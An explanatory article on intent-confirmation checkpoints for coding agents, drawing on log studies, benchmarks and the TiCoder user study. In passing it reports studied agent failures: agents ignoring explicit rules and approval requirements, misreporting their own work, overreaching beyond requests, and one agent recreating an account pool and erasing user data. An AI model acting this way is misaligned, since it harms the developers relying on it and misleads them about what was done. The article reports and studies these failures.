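# Intent-confirmation checkpoints for coding agents: checking the agent's reading of a request before it edits

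## What an intent-confirmation checkpoint is

An intent-confirmation checkpoint is a step at which a coding agent states what it takes the user's request to mean and may not edit any file until the user confirms or corrects that statement. A coding agent is a language model with tools to read files, edit them and run commands. It works on a user's plain-language request in a loop: the model picks a tool, a surrounding program called the harness runs it, and the output goes back to the model to inform its next choice. The loop ends when the model determines that the task is complete, as *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) shows with the code of a small research prototype. Files on disk stay as they are until the harness runs a tool, according to UT Austin's lecture slides *Coding agent fundamentals* (2026). A checkpoint comes after the agent has read the request, and perhaps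 some of the code, and before the harness carries out the first edit.

An intent-confirmation checkpoint is meant to prevent wrong-target work, in which the agent acts on a reading of the request that the user did not intend, even if it does the work well. A reading is the agent's understanding of what the request asks for, made up of the target, the wanted behaviour and the scope.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 recorded sessions for breakdowns that a developer's pushback made visible. In one, a developer with a web page of trending memes asked, "could we paginate?" The agent agreed and built infinite scroll, which loads more memes as the visitor moves down the page. The developer then asked, "how do i navigate to the next page!?", and the agent replied that there was no need to, since the page scrolled. Tang and colleagues infer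 that the developer had expected explicit page controls, though the developer never said so outright. If they are right, the infinite scroll was wrong-target work even if its code ran correctly.

The request was underspecified because it left open a choice on which the user had a preference. The agent's guess was reasonable, since both designs break a long list into portions. Tang and colleagues find this typical of misread intent. In their sessions, the agent seldom misunderstood a request entirely and more often made a vague request concrete in a plausible way.

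### The step in order

The agent first forms a reading of the request. In the pagination case, the target is the trending page, the behaviour is how a visitor gets from the memes on the screen to the next ones, and the scope is the page plus the part of the server that feeds it. Older dialogue systems did a simpler version of this. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, describe how such a system uses what the user says to fill a frame, which is a fixed list of slots such as origin city and departure date. If a user asks for an appointment at 10:30 and the system records 11:30 but gets the person and room right, one of three slots is wrong and the error is easy to find. A coding request has no predefined list of slots, so an agent can leave the way of moving between pages out of its reading and choose one while writing the code, without saying so.

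Next the agent states the reading, with the assumptions it rests on and, in some designs, an estimate of its confidence. A message that would have exposed the difference over pagination could run like this:

> I take this to mean the trending page should load more memes automatically as the visitor scrolls down, with no page numbers or Next button. I assume the other lists on the site stay as they are. I am about 60% sure you want scrolling. Shall I go ahead?

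A developer who wanted a Next button can object after one sentence, because the message describes what a visitor will see and names the alternative it rules out. Here is one that would have hidden the difference:

> I take this to mean you want pagination on the trending page. I will add pagination to the API and update the page to use it. I am 95% sure I have understood. Shall I go ahead?

This has the form of a checkpoint, but it repeats the user's own word, so a developer with either design in mind would agree to it. The agent's real message lay somewhere between the two. It said it would extend the API, the interface through which the page requests memes from the server, and then update the page to "handle pagination and make it scrollable". Only the word "scrollable" hints at the agent's reading, and it is a weak clue because most web pages scroll anyway.

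An agent may have several assumptions to state. In 180 pieces of model-written code, *AssumptionMiner* (2026) found at least two implicit assumptions in every task and 3.8 on average. Its tool lists them for the developer. In the worked example, the developer confirms four and reverses one, replacing the hash function MD5 with bcrypt, and the tool then rewrites only the affected code. A checkpoint needs a similar reply, but this tool presents the list together with the code, so the developer is correcting work that already exists.

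After stating its reading, the agent waits for a reply, and something has to enforce that wait. An instruction such as "do not edit before I reply" relies on the model to comply, and Tang and colleagues report agents that kept ignoring explicit working rules after repeated pushback, including a rule to mark tasks as done only after the developer's approval. Enforcing the wait in the harness is safer, because the harness can block an edit whatever the model proposes. The block has to cover shell commands too, since they can write to files.

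The user can then confirm, correct or refuse. A correction gives the agent more information than a refusal. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce tags from a restaurant-finding system, including one for denying a value and another for denying it and giving the right one. If the user answers the scrolling message with "No", the agent has to find out whether it misread the request or the user has lost interest in the change. If the answer is "No, numbered pages", the agent can revise its reading and start. The design must still settle whether the agent has to present the revised reading for a second confirmation, because it can misread a correction as easily as a request.

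### Which error each kind of approval can catch

Developers already approve things at several points in an agent's work. These approvals are easy to confuse with intent-confirmation checkpoints, but the user answers a different question in each.

| Step | Question to the user | Error it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Is this what you meant? | A wrong reading, before any edit |
| Clarifying question | What do you want on this point? | A gap that the agent has noticed |
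| Permission prompt | May this action run? | A harmful or forbidden action |
| Plan approval | Is this the right way to go about it? | A poor approach, and a wrong reading if the plan describes behaviour |
| Review of the finished change | Did the change do the job? | Any error the reviewer can see, after the work is done |

A clarifying question asks about a missing or unclear detail and may not reveal the agent's whole reading of the request. *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems*, an older textbook chapter, describes a film-recommendation system that can either confirm its reading ("Do you want movies directed by Christopher Nolan?") or elicit a detail ("Which movie are you talking about?"). An agent elicits details it knows are missing, so it won't ask about a misreading it doesn't suspect, but stating its full reading may still reveal the mistake. In the pagination case, if the agent had asked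 how many memes to load at a time, the developer could have answered "twenty" and still received infinite scroll.

Confirming a reading and asking for a missing detail can overlap. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of clarification skills, describes a model that was given the vague instruction to "organize" a list and asked whether this meant sorting and, if so, in which order. The first part of that question confirms a reading, and the second elicits a detail. A weaker model sorted the list by ID in ascending order without asking anything. Because of this overlap, evidence about clarifying questions is relevant to checkpoints, but it mostly concerns doubts the agent already had.

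A permission prompt asks the user to approve one action, such as running a command, whatever its purpose. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a documentation page for the coding agent Claude Code, describes a Manual mode that stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. If the agent in the pagination case stopped this way before each edit, the first prompt would show the change to the API that lets the server deliver memes in portions. Page-by-page navigation needs the same change, so the developer could read every line and find nothing wrong. The prompt for the page would show code that loads memes on scrolling, and a careful reader could catch the misreading there, but by then the agent would have changed one file and drafted the other.

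Permission prompts also catch errors that a checkpoint would let through. In another episode from Tang and colleagues, a developer wanted passwordless login, and the agent changed the cloud configuration in ways that recreated the pool of user accounts. The developer reported that earlier user data was gone. Confirming "You want passwordless login" would not have prevented this, because that reading was correct. A permission prompt before the command that replaced the accounts might have prevented it.

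Plan approval comes closest to a checkpoint. Many coding agents have a plan mode, in which the agent may explore and propose a plan but may not edit project files. In Craft's *Plan Mode*, for instance, the agent can read and ask questions but cannot write files or run shell commands, and it ends by offering its plan for approval or refinement. This blocks edits as a checkpoint requires, but the plan may not say what the change should do. According to UT Austin's slides, the user reads the approach, the files it will touch and the tradeoffs it accepts. A plan to "modify the trending API and update the trending page" names the right files and fits both designs, so a developer who approves it has agreed to where the agent will work but not to any particular behaviour. The plan would be a checkpoint on the agent's reading of the request if it included one more sentence about what the visitor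 will see. A checkpoint doesn't need a plan, since a user can confirm what a change should do before anyone has decided how to make it.

Reviewing the finished change can catch the widest range of misreadings. The pagination developer noticed the mistake by looking at the page, without any special step. But by then the agent had already built the wrong thing, and the developer had to argue with an agent that treated its own design as correct. Automated tests would not have helped much if the agent had written them for infinite scroll.

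A checkpoint can't catch some failures. Tang and colleagues separate misreading the request from misreading the project, as when an agent was clearly asked to repair a build but blamed a stale configuration for errors that came from files in the codebase. They also treat overreach, meaning action beyond what the developer asked for, as a separate category. A checkpoint can catch overreach only if it arises before the confirmation. One developer asked why slide 2 was showing in landscape. The agent took the question for a complaint and changed the format of the slides, when the developer wanted the whole presentation in 16:9 landscape. Stating the agent's reading ("you want these slides changed") would have exposed the mistake, so the reading has to include whether the user wants an edit at all. A checkpoint would miss extra infrastructure that an agent decides to add halfway through a correctly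 understood task, because the decision comes after the confirmation.

### What the confidence number is for

An agent's stated confidence, a probability given in words or numbers, is ambiguous unless it is clear what the probability refers to. An agent may be 95% sure that it can build a working infinite scroll but only 60% sure that the developer wants one. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, argues that a single score conflates the two. A low score may mean a hard task or an unclear request, and an agent that settles on an arbitrary interpretation can report a high score and fail silently. In his method, the model reports two numbers at each step, its confidence in the next action and its uncertainty about the request. The uncertainty score runs from 0, where the goal has exactly one correct interpretation, through 0.5, where the user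 probably has an unstated preference, to 1, where critical details are missing.

An agent can use such a number to decide whether to stop. In Matsnev's design, the agent must ask for clarification whenever request uncertainty reaches a threshold, by default 0.5. He tested it on shopping and household tasks, half of them deliberately underspecified, and used the F1 score to measure how well the agent's questions matched the tasks that needed them. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both needless and missed questions. Averaged over five models, the two-number design scored about 0.28 higher than a version with a single confidence figure. It is unclear how much of that gain comes from separating the numbers, because only the two-number design also had a rule requiring the agent to ask when a number reached a threshold. Request uncertainty measures how much the user left open, which is not quite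 what a checkpoint needs, because an agent can guess an open choice correctly or misread a complete request.

Another use is to show the developer which part of the reading to check, which requires the agent to give a separate confidence for each part. Suppose it gives 98% for the target, 90% for the scope and 55% for the behaviour. If the three are independent, the chance that the whole reading is right is 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.55, or about 49%. The developer can tell from the 49% that something may be wrong, but needs the 55% to know to check the sentence about scrolling.

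The agent can also use the number to decide when to stop asking. It re-estimates its confidence after each reply and starts work once another question is no longer worth the interruption. The film-recommendation system learned this balance from a large reward for ending with the right details, a large penalty for ending with wrong ones, and a small penalty for every question, to keep it from confirming everything. Other designs don't use a number. The instructions in *SWE-Clar* (2026) have an agent inspect the existing code, ask focused questions and decide when it has asked enough, without implementing anything in that phase. *CONTRA* (2026) compares methods of asking under a fixed budget of five questions.

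These uses require different things of the confidence score. To show the developer which part of a reading is weak, the score only has to be lower for that part than for the others. A threshold for stopping requires more, because a given score has to mean roughly the same thing from one request to the next. A rule for ending the questions works only if the score rises when an answer settles something and stays the same otherwise.

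### Unconditional and conditional checkpoints

A checkpoint can be unconditional, stopping on every request, or conditional, stopping only when an estimate, such as stated confidence, indicates that a misreading is likely enough. The estimate can come from outside the agent that does the work. In *Curiosity by Design* (2025), a separate classifier labels coding prompts as clear or unclear, and the assistant asks a question only when the prompt is unclear.

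Dialogue systems had graded versions of this checkpoint long before coding agents existed. Jurafsky and Martin describe a scheme with three confidence thresholds. Below the first, the system says that it did not understand. Above the first, it confirms explicitly ("Is that correct?"). Above the second, it confirms implicitly, by working its understanding into the next thing it says, and above the third it does not confirm. Explicit confirmation makes errors easier to correct but takes time and sounds awkward. In this scheme, the agent's message about making the page scrollable was an implicit confirmation. A caller booking travel can reply right after an implicit confirmation, but the meme-page developer could reply only after the agent had built the feature.

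A conditional checkpoint can miss a misreading when the agent is confident in it. If the model had been sure that "paginate" meant infinite scroll, it would have reported a high confidence score and started editing. An unconditional checkpoint would have paused for confirmation, but it would also pause on every request the agent had understood correctly, and Tang and colleagues found that some developers had told their agents not to ask for confirmation.

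To catch an error, a checkpoint must stop the agent and the user must notice the mistake. The detection rate is the probability that a user who sees a wrong reading notices that it is wrong. If an agent misreads 100 requests and the detection rate is 70%, an unconditional checkpoint, which stops on all 100, catches 70 of them. A conditional checkpoint that stops on 60 of the 100 catches 42, provided users are equally alert in both cases. Users who rarely see a checkpoint may read it more closely, which would narrow the gap.

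Experiments can easily miss this second half. Many replace the developer with a simulated user, a program that answers the agent's questions and is usually a language model given the full specification. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) builds its simulated user from a recorded session. A model first writes down what the original user wanted and when those wishes changed, and the simulated user works from that record while a different agent attempts the same task. Matsnev's tests are simpler and reveal the complete goal as soon as the agent asks for clarification on an underspecified task. This measures how much a good answer helps an agent, but not how often a developer in a hurry would have read "make it scrollable" and seen the problem.

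## How often coding agents misread requests

A checkpoint only helps when the agent would otherwise misread a request, so its value depends on how often that happens. Measuring this directly would require comparing the agent's reading of a sample of ordinary requests with the developers' own accounts of what they meant. The large studies count complaints instead. Tang and colleagues found 16,118 episodes of developer pushback in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. In about 27% of those episodes, the agent had acted on a wrong interpretation of what the developer wanted.

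### Counting breakdowns in recorded sessions

Most of the sessions (14,789) come from chat histories that developers exported with the tool SpecStory and left in public GitHub repositories between September 2024 and April 2026. The other 5,785 come from the first release of the dataset of command-line sessions in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). About 12,200 of the combined sessions took place in a code editor and the rest on the command line. Developers who publish their logs are mostly early adopters working on public projects, so private company projects are largely missing.

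To find the episodes, Tang and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.4 read each session in full, because a complaint in the eighth message may only make sense in light of an instruction in the third. For each episode, the model recorded what the developer wanted and what the agent did, with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, the model checked whether the quotations supported the claim and kept 16,118 of 29,896 records. About 42% of the rejected records mainly reflected the model's own idea of how an agent should behave, usually with no objection from the developer. The rest relied on details that couldn't be confirmed from the log, such as whether the agent had really edited a file.

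Two human experts then read 200 of the surviving records and judged 93% to be genuine breakdowns. They also rated how completely the method had covered 30 sessions, and the average was 1.77 on a scale where 2 meant it had missed nothing. These checks support the count of visible breakdowns, but that count misses cases where a developer silently fixes the code or accepts the wrong design.

GPT-5.4 also labelled each episode by the form and cause of the failure. On 100 episodes that two researchers had labelled by hand, its labels matched theirs 84% of the time for form and 72% for cause. The figures on causes are less reliable, because the researchers had agreed on the cause in only 65% of cases before they settled their differences.

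Tang and colleagues trace 44.10% of the misread-intent episodes, or about 12% of all episodes, to an underspecified request, such as the developer's request for pagination. The real share may be higher. The labelling instructions defined misread intent as wrongly interpreting something the request had left open, but they also called for a single cause where possible. The labelling model could therefore assign another cause, or mark the cause as unknown, when the request was also vague. If the 44.10% is roughly right, though, questions about gaps in the wording would miss many misreadings.

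### Which failures a stated reading could expose

The seven kinds of failure below, and their shares, come from Tang and colleagues. They did not test checkpoints, so the last column is a judgement based on how they define each kind. About 30% of episodes have more than one label, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Kind of failure | Share of episodes | Could a stated reading expose it? |
|---|---|---|
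| Breaking an explicit constraint | 38.33% | Rarely: the agent can restate the constraint correctly and then break it |
| Misreading the developer's intent | 26.95% | Often |
| Misreporting its own work | 22.58% | No: the report comes after the work |
| Faulty implementation | 17.82% | No: the reading is right and the code is wrong |
| Wrong diagnosis of the project | 11.56% | Sometimes, if the reading names the suspected cause |
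| Overreach | 10.20% | Sometimes, if the agent already intends the extra work |
| Malformed command or tool call | 2.87% | No |

Misread intent is the category best suited to a checkpoint because the agent has usually made the mistake before its first edit. But the category also includes solutions more elaborate than the developer wanted, and an agent may not decide how elaborate to make the solution until it is writing the code.

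Broken constraints are the largest category, and a checkpoint would do little about most of them. In 73.68% of these episodes, the agent had received a clear instruction and failed to follow it. One developer, for example, told the agent to reuse an existing to-do list. An agent could repeat that instruction at a checkpoint, get the developer's approval, and still make a new list. A checkpoint is more likely to help with the 4.91% of violations in which the agent's usual habits override what the developer asked for. One developer wanted a script with as little code as possible, and the agent added checks for edge cases in data that was already valid. If the agent had mentioned those checks before editing, the developer could have rejected them.

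In 39.29% of overreach episodes, the agent had also misread the developer's intent. About 33% of all episodes involve overreach, misread intent or both. These are the main failures a checkpoint could prevent, but it would miss some because agents wouldn't always state their wrong readings and developers wouldn't always notice them.

A wrong diagnosis is harder to classify. In some episodes, agents kept repairing a program's initialisation when the fault was in a file path or in how two parts fitted together. If an agent had first said that it was targeting the initialisation code, a developer would have had reason to object only if they already suspected the fault was elsewhere.

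When a request is complete, agents also seem to misdiagnose the problem more often than they misread the request. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, studied the written reasoning of four open-weight models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that describes the required behaviour in detail. A language model split the reasoning into individual claims, and a second agent checked each one against the task description, the code and the documentation. The second agent judged 5.5% of the claims about requirements wrong, compared with 13.5% of the claims about how the existing code behaved and 14.7% of the claims that a particular fix would work. Two authors reviewed 896 of the claims it had marked as wrong and agreed with it on 86.3%.

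A run contained about 61 claims about requirements on average, so an error rate of 5.5% per claim means roughly three wrong ones per run. Most wrong claims of any kind did no harm, because the agent later found the mistake or the finished code did not depend on it. In two-thirds of the mistakes about requirements, the agent understood the demand but applied it to too many or too few cases. For instance, one model decided that a task only asked for a command parser to accept a certain argument, so it left the parser's command suggestions off by default. The result passed the benchmark's tests but was still wrong. A checkpoint could have caught this if the agent had stated what it thought the requirement covered.

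Wang and colleagues also corrected wrong claims of every type, wherever they could link the claim to a defect. They corrected one claim at a time, in a message sent just before the agent submitted its work. The agent fixed the linked defect in 89.0% of cases, although only 11.5% of the corrections made the whole task pass. So agents usually act on a correction. But the researchers knew what to correct because they had first built a working solution, which a developer at a checkpoint rarely has.

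### From complaints to a rate per request

The 26.95% is the share of developer pushback episodes that involved a misreading, so it does not mean that agents misread a quarter of requests. If a developer sends 200 messages and pushes back 10 times, 3 of them over a misreading, misreadings account for 30% of episodes, but only 1.5% of messages led to a visible misreading.

Tang and colleagues report 0.132 breakdowns of all kinds per user message in editor sessions and 0.051 on the command line. Multiplying each figure by the share of breakdowns that involved misread intent in that setting gives about one visible misreading per 27 messages in an editor and one per 80 on the command line. These estimates are rough because multiplying averages may not give the exact rate. The rate per request must be higher, because many messages only answer the agent or tell it to continue.

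On the command line, 49.49% of episodes involve a broken constraint, compared with 32.26% in an editor, and underspecified requests cause a smaller share than they do in an editor. A checkpoint may not help command-line users more, even though they tend to hand over larger tasks, because a larger part of their trouble comes from agents that break clear instructions.

The September 2026 release of SWE-chat contains almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 prompts. Baumann and colleagues report that users in the Claude Code sessions pushed back after 45.7% of prompts and interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, or 50.2% altogether. The pushback rate is about nine times the rate of command-line breakdowns in the other study, although the two studies share some sessions.

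Much of the gap comes from what each study counts. Baumann and colleagues classify every prompt separately and count corrections, rejections and reports that something doesn't work as pushback, so "actually, let's do X instead" counts even if the agent understood the original request. Tang and colleagues recorded only breakdowns that materially held up the developer's work, and one breakdown can span several messages. A small language model assigned the SWE-chat labels, and it agreed with human judges on whether a prompt was pushback in 79 of 100 cases. The 45.7% therefore mostly measures how often developers steer their agents, and only an unknown part of it reflects misreadings.

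Data from inside a company helps fill another gap, the lack of private projects. Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, ran language-model classifiers over 42,920 recorded runs of a coding agent at Meta. The classifiers marked 15.95% of the runs for not following instructions and 6.62% for unrequested changes. These are rates per run, so a long run with many messages counts once. The first category includes ignored constraints and overlong explanations as well as misreadings. The classifiers could also mark a run when the developer had not complained, so they could count failures that the developer never mentioned. But this risks the same mistake that accounted for many of the rejected records in the study of public logs, where a model faulted the agent by the model's own standards.

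For *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 professional developers use an agent in the Cursor editor on 33 open issues. The agent changed code after 38% of the prompts that did not ask for a code change. Not all of these changes were unwelcome, since one participant said that the agent had anticipated what they wanted. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model several generations old by late 2026, so the 38% is not a good estimate of the current rate.

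Breakdowns vary with the type of work and with how the previous session went. Front-end work was one of the two topics in SWE-chat with the highest rate of pushback, at 74%. That fits the pagination example, since a short request about a web page leaves many visible choices open. But visible results are also easier to complain about. Tang and colleagues found at least one breakdown in 51.9% of sessions that followed a troubled session in the same repository, compared with 33.6% of those that followed a smooth one.

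Coding agents seldom ask whether they have understood a request. In the SWE-chat dataset, Claude Code asked the user for clarification in about 3% of turns. Across the agents in the dataset, the rate was 6.8% for prompts that called for writing code. Baumann and colleagues note that their 3% is much lower than the rate in Anthropic's study of Claude Code usage, so it may not hold for other users. At either rate, in most of the logged work no one had first checked the agent's reading of the request.

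When Claude Code finishes planning, it calls a tool that shows the plan to the user. That tool makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls in SWE-chat, but it is the last call in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted. Baumann and colleagues interpret this as users redirecting the agent before it changes any code. Some of those users may have disliked the agent's approach rather than its reading of the request, but the figure still suggests that developers use a pause before editing to redirect the agent.

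### What the breakdowns cost

In 90.50% of the breakdowns that Tang and colleagues classified, the developer lost only time, attention or trust. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. These figures cover all kinds of failure, not just misreadings, and a model assigned the severity labels, which matched human labels only 64% of the time. Even so, they suggest that a checkpoint would usually just save the developer some rework. The few severe cases mostly involved agents that crossed an explicit limit on what they were allowed to do, which permission prompts should handle.

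The amount of rework caused by misread requests is harder to measure. In the SWE-chat dataset, 59.4% of the code that agents produced ended up in a commit (a saved version of the project), and users deleted another 29.8% before committing. Some of the deleted code presumably came from misread requests, but developers also delete experiments and code that doesn't run. The dataset also leaves out sessions whose output the user abandoned completely, so the true share of code that gets committed is probably lower.

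Only 9.33% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues collected have a visible resolution, meaning a clear sign in the log that the problem was fixed. Other problems may have been solved without leaving such a sign, since developers are more likely to report a failure than to confirm a success. They may also repair the code outside the chat or end the session.

Of the 1,504 visible resolutions, 91.49% came after the developer pointed out the problem. The agent corrected itself in 2.99%, and the developer took over in 5.52%. These figures support the conclusion that once a mistake has lasted long enough for the developer to complain, the agent rarely repairs it without being told. They don't measure how often agents notice their own misreadings, because the study collected only breakdowns that had drawn a correction or pushback. That left out most cases in which an agent changed course before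 the developer said anything.

### Whether misreadings are becoming rarer

Breakdowns per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Tang and colleagues fitted a linear trend of about ten fewer breakdowns per hundred messages over a year. Part of that fall may be due to command-line sessions, which have fewer breakdowns per message and made up more of the later data. The study reports separate trends by setting for the mix of failures, but not for the overall rate.

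The share of episodes due to misread intent fell in the combined data but showed no significant trend in editor or command-line sessions taken separately. Misread intent accounts for a smaller share of episodes in command-line sessions than in editor sessions, so growth in command-line use could produce the combined fall even if agents read requests no better than before. The share due to broken constraints rose in both settings over the same period. If the overall rate of episodes per message fell within each setting, misreadings became rarer too, but only about as fast as other failures.

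SWE-chat covers the months after that but uses a broader measure of pushback. From January to September 2026, the rates of user pushback, user interruptions and agent requests for clarification all stayed roughly level. Agents could be making fewer mistakes on the same work while developers give them harder or vaguer requests, but the two effects cannot be separated in the logs.

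## How an agent can present its reading for checking

A developer can only correct the parts of a reading that they can see. Suppose one writes, "Remove the duplicates from the customer export." The project has two exports, a file that staff download from the customers page and a nightly file for the accounting department. An agent could state its reading like this:

> I will change the file that staff download from the customers page so that each email address appears only once. I won't change the customer records or the nightly accounting file. Your request doesn't define a duplicate, so I'm assuming it means two rows with the same email address, and that I should keep the newer row. You might instead want me to remove only rows that match in every column, which would keep both rows for a customer with two delivery addresses. Is that right?

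The message has five parts, and each can expose a different misreading.

| Part of the message | In this example | What the developer may have wanted instead |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The download on the customers page | A change to the accounting file |
| Behaviour that will change | Each email address appears once | Duplicates marked, not removed |
| What stays unchanged | Customer records and the accounting file | Duplicate records deleted from the database too |
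| Assumptions not found in the request | Same email means duplicate; the newer row stays | Both members of a couple who share an email address |
| Strongest rival reading | Drop only rows that match in every column | One row for each delivery address |

These five parts are based on the kinds of failure that Tang and colleagues found in developers' logs, not on an experiment that compared checkpoint messages. An agent can't list everything it will leave alone, so it should name the things closest to the change, which a developer might expect to change as well. It can't list every assumption either, so it should list those where a different choice would give the developer a different result, such as which row stays, and leave the name of a new helper function for code review.

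The alternative reading needs the most care. If the agent offers an implausible one, such as removing the export altogether, its main reading will look right by comparison. A good alternative is something a reasonable person could have meant by the same words, and it leads to a visibly different result.

Vendors already recommend most of the other parts to people who write requests. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* suggests that a prompt give the goal, the context, the constraints and what must be true when the work is done. Anthropic's best-practice guide for Claude Code favours specifications that name the files and interfaces involved, state what is out of scope and end with a check that the feature works. Neither list includes a rival reading, which developers rarely think to supply because they see only one meaning in their request.

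### Four formats for the same request

The message about the customer export is a free restatement. This format can cover all five parts and works for any request, but the developer has to read a paragraph and notice the one wrong clause. A restatement that repeats the developer's own words can also hide a misreading, as in the pagination example.

The agent could offer a choice instead: "What counts as a duplicate? (a) Two rows with the same email address. (b) Two rows that match in every column. (c) Something else." The developer then only has to recognise what they want, rather than find a mistake. A choice works best when the right answer is among the options. Here, (a) and (b) both rest on the agent's assumption that the developer meant the download, so a developer who meant the accounting file could pick (a) and still get a change to the wrong file.

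A full plan might propose adding a function that drops repeated rows to a file called `customer_download.py`, calling it from the customers page, and writing a test. A developer who knows the code could notice from the file name that the agent has the wrong target, but still couldn't tell from "repeated rows" what the agent will treat as a repeat. In Claude Code, a practical advantage of the plan is that the developer can open it in a text editor and correct a line directly.

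The last format is a concrete example: "Ana Ruiz has two rows with the same email address, an older one for Madrid and a newer one for Seville. After the change, only Seville will be in the file. Is that right?" A developer who uses the file to send parcels to both addresses will see the problem immediately. The example is clear about this case but covers nothing else, so after a yes the agent still wouldn't know whether the accounting file should change. For this request, the best message would probably combine a sentence or two on the target and scope with one example for which the likely readings give different results.

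### TiCoder: asking about tests before showing code

Researchers developed the example format for code generators that write one function at a time. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) presented a system called TiCoder, which Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues later tried with programmers in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024).

The developer gives TiCoder a description of the function and its header. A language model then writes candidate functions and tests. Each test pairs an input with an expected output. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and shows the developer one test before showing any code. The developer answers that the test should pass, that it should fail, or that the function isn't defined for that input. In a second version, a developer who rejects a test can also give the correct output. TiCoder discards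 the candidates that contradict the answer and moves on to another test. After a fixed number of questions, or when no tests are left, it shows the remaining candidates, ranked, with the tests the developer approved.

One request in the paper is for a function that returns true if a string contains "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". Some candidate functions accept `aa_bb_cc` and others don't, so TiCoder asks whether that string should return true. A developer who had exactly two sequences in mind answers no, and TiCoder discards the candidates that accept the string. Without the question, the developer might never have thought to mention the limit of two.

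TiCoder picks the test that divides the candidates most evenly. If *p* candidates pass a test and *f* fail it, the test's score is

min(*p*, *f*) / max(*p*, *f*)

and the score is zero if no candidate does either. With 100 candidates, a test that 50 pass and 50 fail scores 1, and it removes half of them whichever way the developer answers. A test that 90 pass and 10 fail scores 0.11. If the developer says it should pass, only 10 candidates go. A test that every candidate passes scores 0, since approving it would remove nothing.

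A coding agent could use the same method to find the strongest rival reading. It would draft two or more versions outside the project, run them on the same data and look for a case where the results differ. In the customer export, it would find someone like Ana Ruiz. But the method only finds rivals that the model is inclined to write. If every draft treats a shared email address as a duplicate, their results won't differ on that point and the assumption will stay hidden.

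Even when drafts differ, the highest-scoring question can be useless. Fakhoury and colleagues describe a function whose reference solution divides by zero and crashes on an empty list. Of 80 distinct candidates, 8 passed a test on the empty list, 11 failed it and 61 crashed. The score excludes crashes, so this test scored highest, at 8/11 (0.73). But because the reference solution crashes, the right answer was "undefined", which removes no candidates.

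### What the TiCoder user study found

Fakhoury and colleagues tested the method with 15 programmers. A later overview, *Intent Formalization* (2026), calls them professional developers, but the study lists six from industry and nine from academia. Each person did three short Python tasks, using a different assistant for each, and the researchers rotated which assistant went with which task. Every task came with five versions of a function, one correct and four buggy ones written by GPT-3.5. The participant had 15 minutes to pick the correct version or decide that none was correct.

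The first assistant showed all five versions immediately. The second began by showing the participant two tests and asking whether each should pass. The third showed only the inputs from those tests and asked the participant to supply the output. The second and third assistants then removed the versions that contradicted the answers, which left three or four if the participant had answered correctly.

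| Average result | No tests | Judge a test | Supply the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks answered correctly | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Time per task | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load (0 to 100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |

The only statistically significant difference in correctness was between 40% and 84%. Participants reported a significantly lower load with either kind of test. The differences in time were not significant, so in this small study answering two questions did not measurably slow people down.

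Clearer intent can't explain all of the gain in correctness, because people who judged tests also had fewer versions of the code left to inspect and two ready-made tests to run on them. The researchers also supplied the task descriptions and answered questions about them, so no participant had to notice that an assistant had misunderstood their own request. The study gives good reason to think that examples help people check code, but it is weaker evidence that examples would reveal a coding agent's misreading.

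The mistakes participants made are more informative for a checkpoint. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with the output 0 correctly approved it. When the assistant hid the output and asked participants to supply it, half answered 3, presumably because they looked for the first gap inside the list. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that if the assistant had proposed 3, people might not have caught the error. In another task, however, everyone who was asked to judge the wrong tests said that they should fail.

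Asking a developer to predict the result may reveal a misunderstanding that a yes-or-no question would miss, but it also gives the developer a chance to make a new mistake. A wrong answer in TiCoder removes every correct candidate, and a wrong confirmation at a checkpoint makes the agent's mistake look like something the developer asked for. Fakhoury and colleagues conclude that people need a way to skip a question they can't answer. Developers also need to be ready to say no, since the 2022 paper found that the first test TiCoder showed matched the intended behaviour in only 61% of problems on one benchmark and 73% on another.

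All three tasks involved small functions with simple inputs and outputs. Fakhoury and colleagues doubt that people could judge tests as easily when the tests need an elaborate framework. For a web page, the agent could describe what a visitor does and then sees, which is as concrete as a test but needs no code. Where real tests are practical, an approved test also stays in the project, where it can catch a later change that breaks the agreed behaviour.

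### Reading the project before stating a reading

An agent that states its reading before it opens any files will ask about things it could have looked up. In the customer export, a few minutes of searching might show that the database doesn't allow two customers to have the same email address. The agent then doesn't have to account for couples who share one, and the repeated rows must come from customers with several delivery addresses. It can also rule out the reading that it should remove only rows that match in every column, because the repeated rows have different delivery addresses and that change would remove nothing.

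After the search, the agent can ask a better question: "A customer with two delivery addresses now gets two rows. Should the file keep only the newer address, or put both on one row?" Nobody could have asked this from the wording of the request alone. The agent can also name the exact file it intends to change, so that a developer who meant the accounting file can object.

The answer may be outside the code. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) describes an agent that can read a GitHub issue or inspect a database schema while it plans. If the request came from a complaint in the issue tracker, that complaint may explain which duplicates bothered people.

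Exploration can also mislead the agent. Existing code shows how the project works now, which may be what the developer wants to change. Wang and colleagues found that agents also misjudge how existing code behaves. If the message names the file each important fact came from, the developer can at least check those facts.

Everything the agent reads also takes up space in its context window, the limited amount of text the model can work with at once, and Anthropic warns that performance drops as the window fills. In its guide, Anthropic suggests giving the search to subagents, which read files in separate windows and return a summary. For larger features, it recommends having Claude interview the developer, write a specification and then carry it out in a fresh session. The new session won't contain the earlier conversation, so the specification has to include whatever the developer confirmed.

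### What current tools block and show

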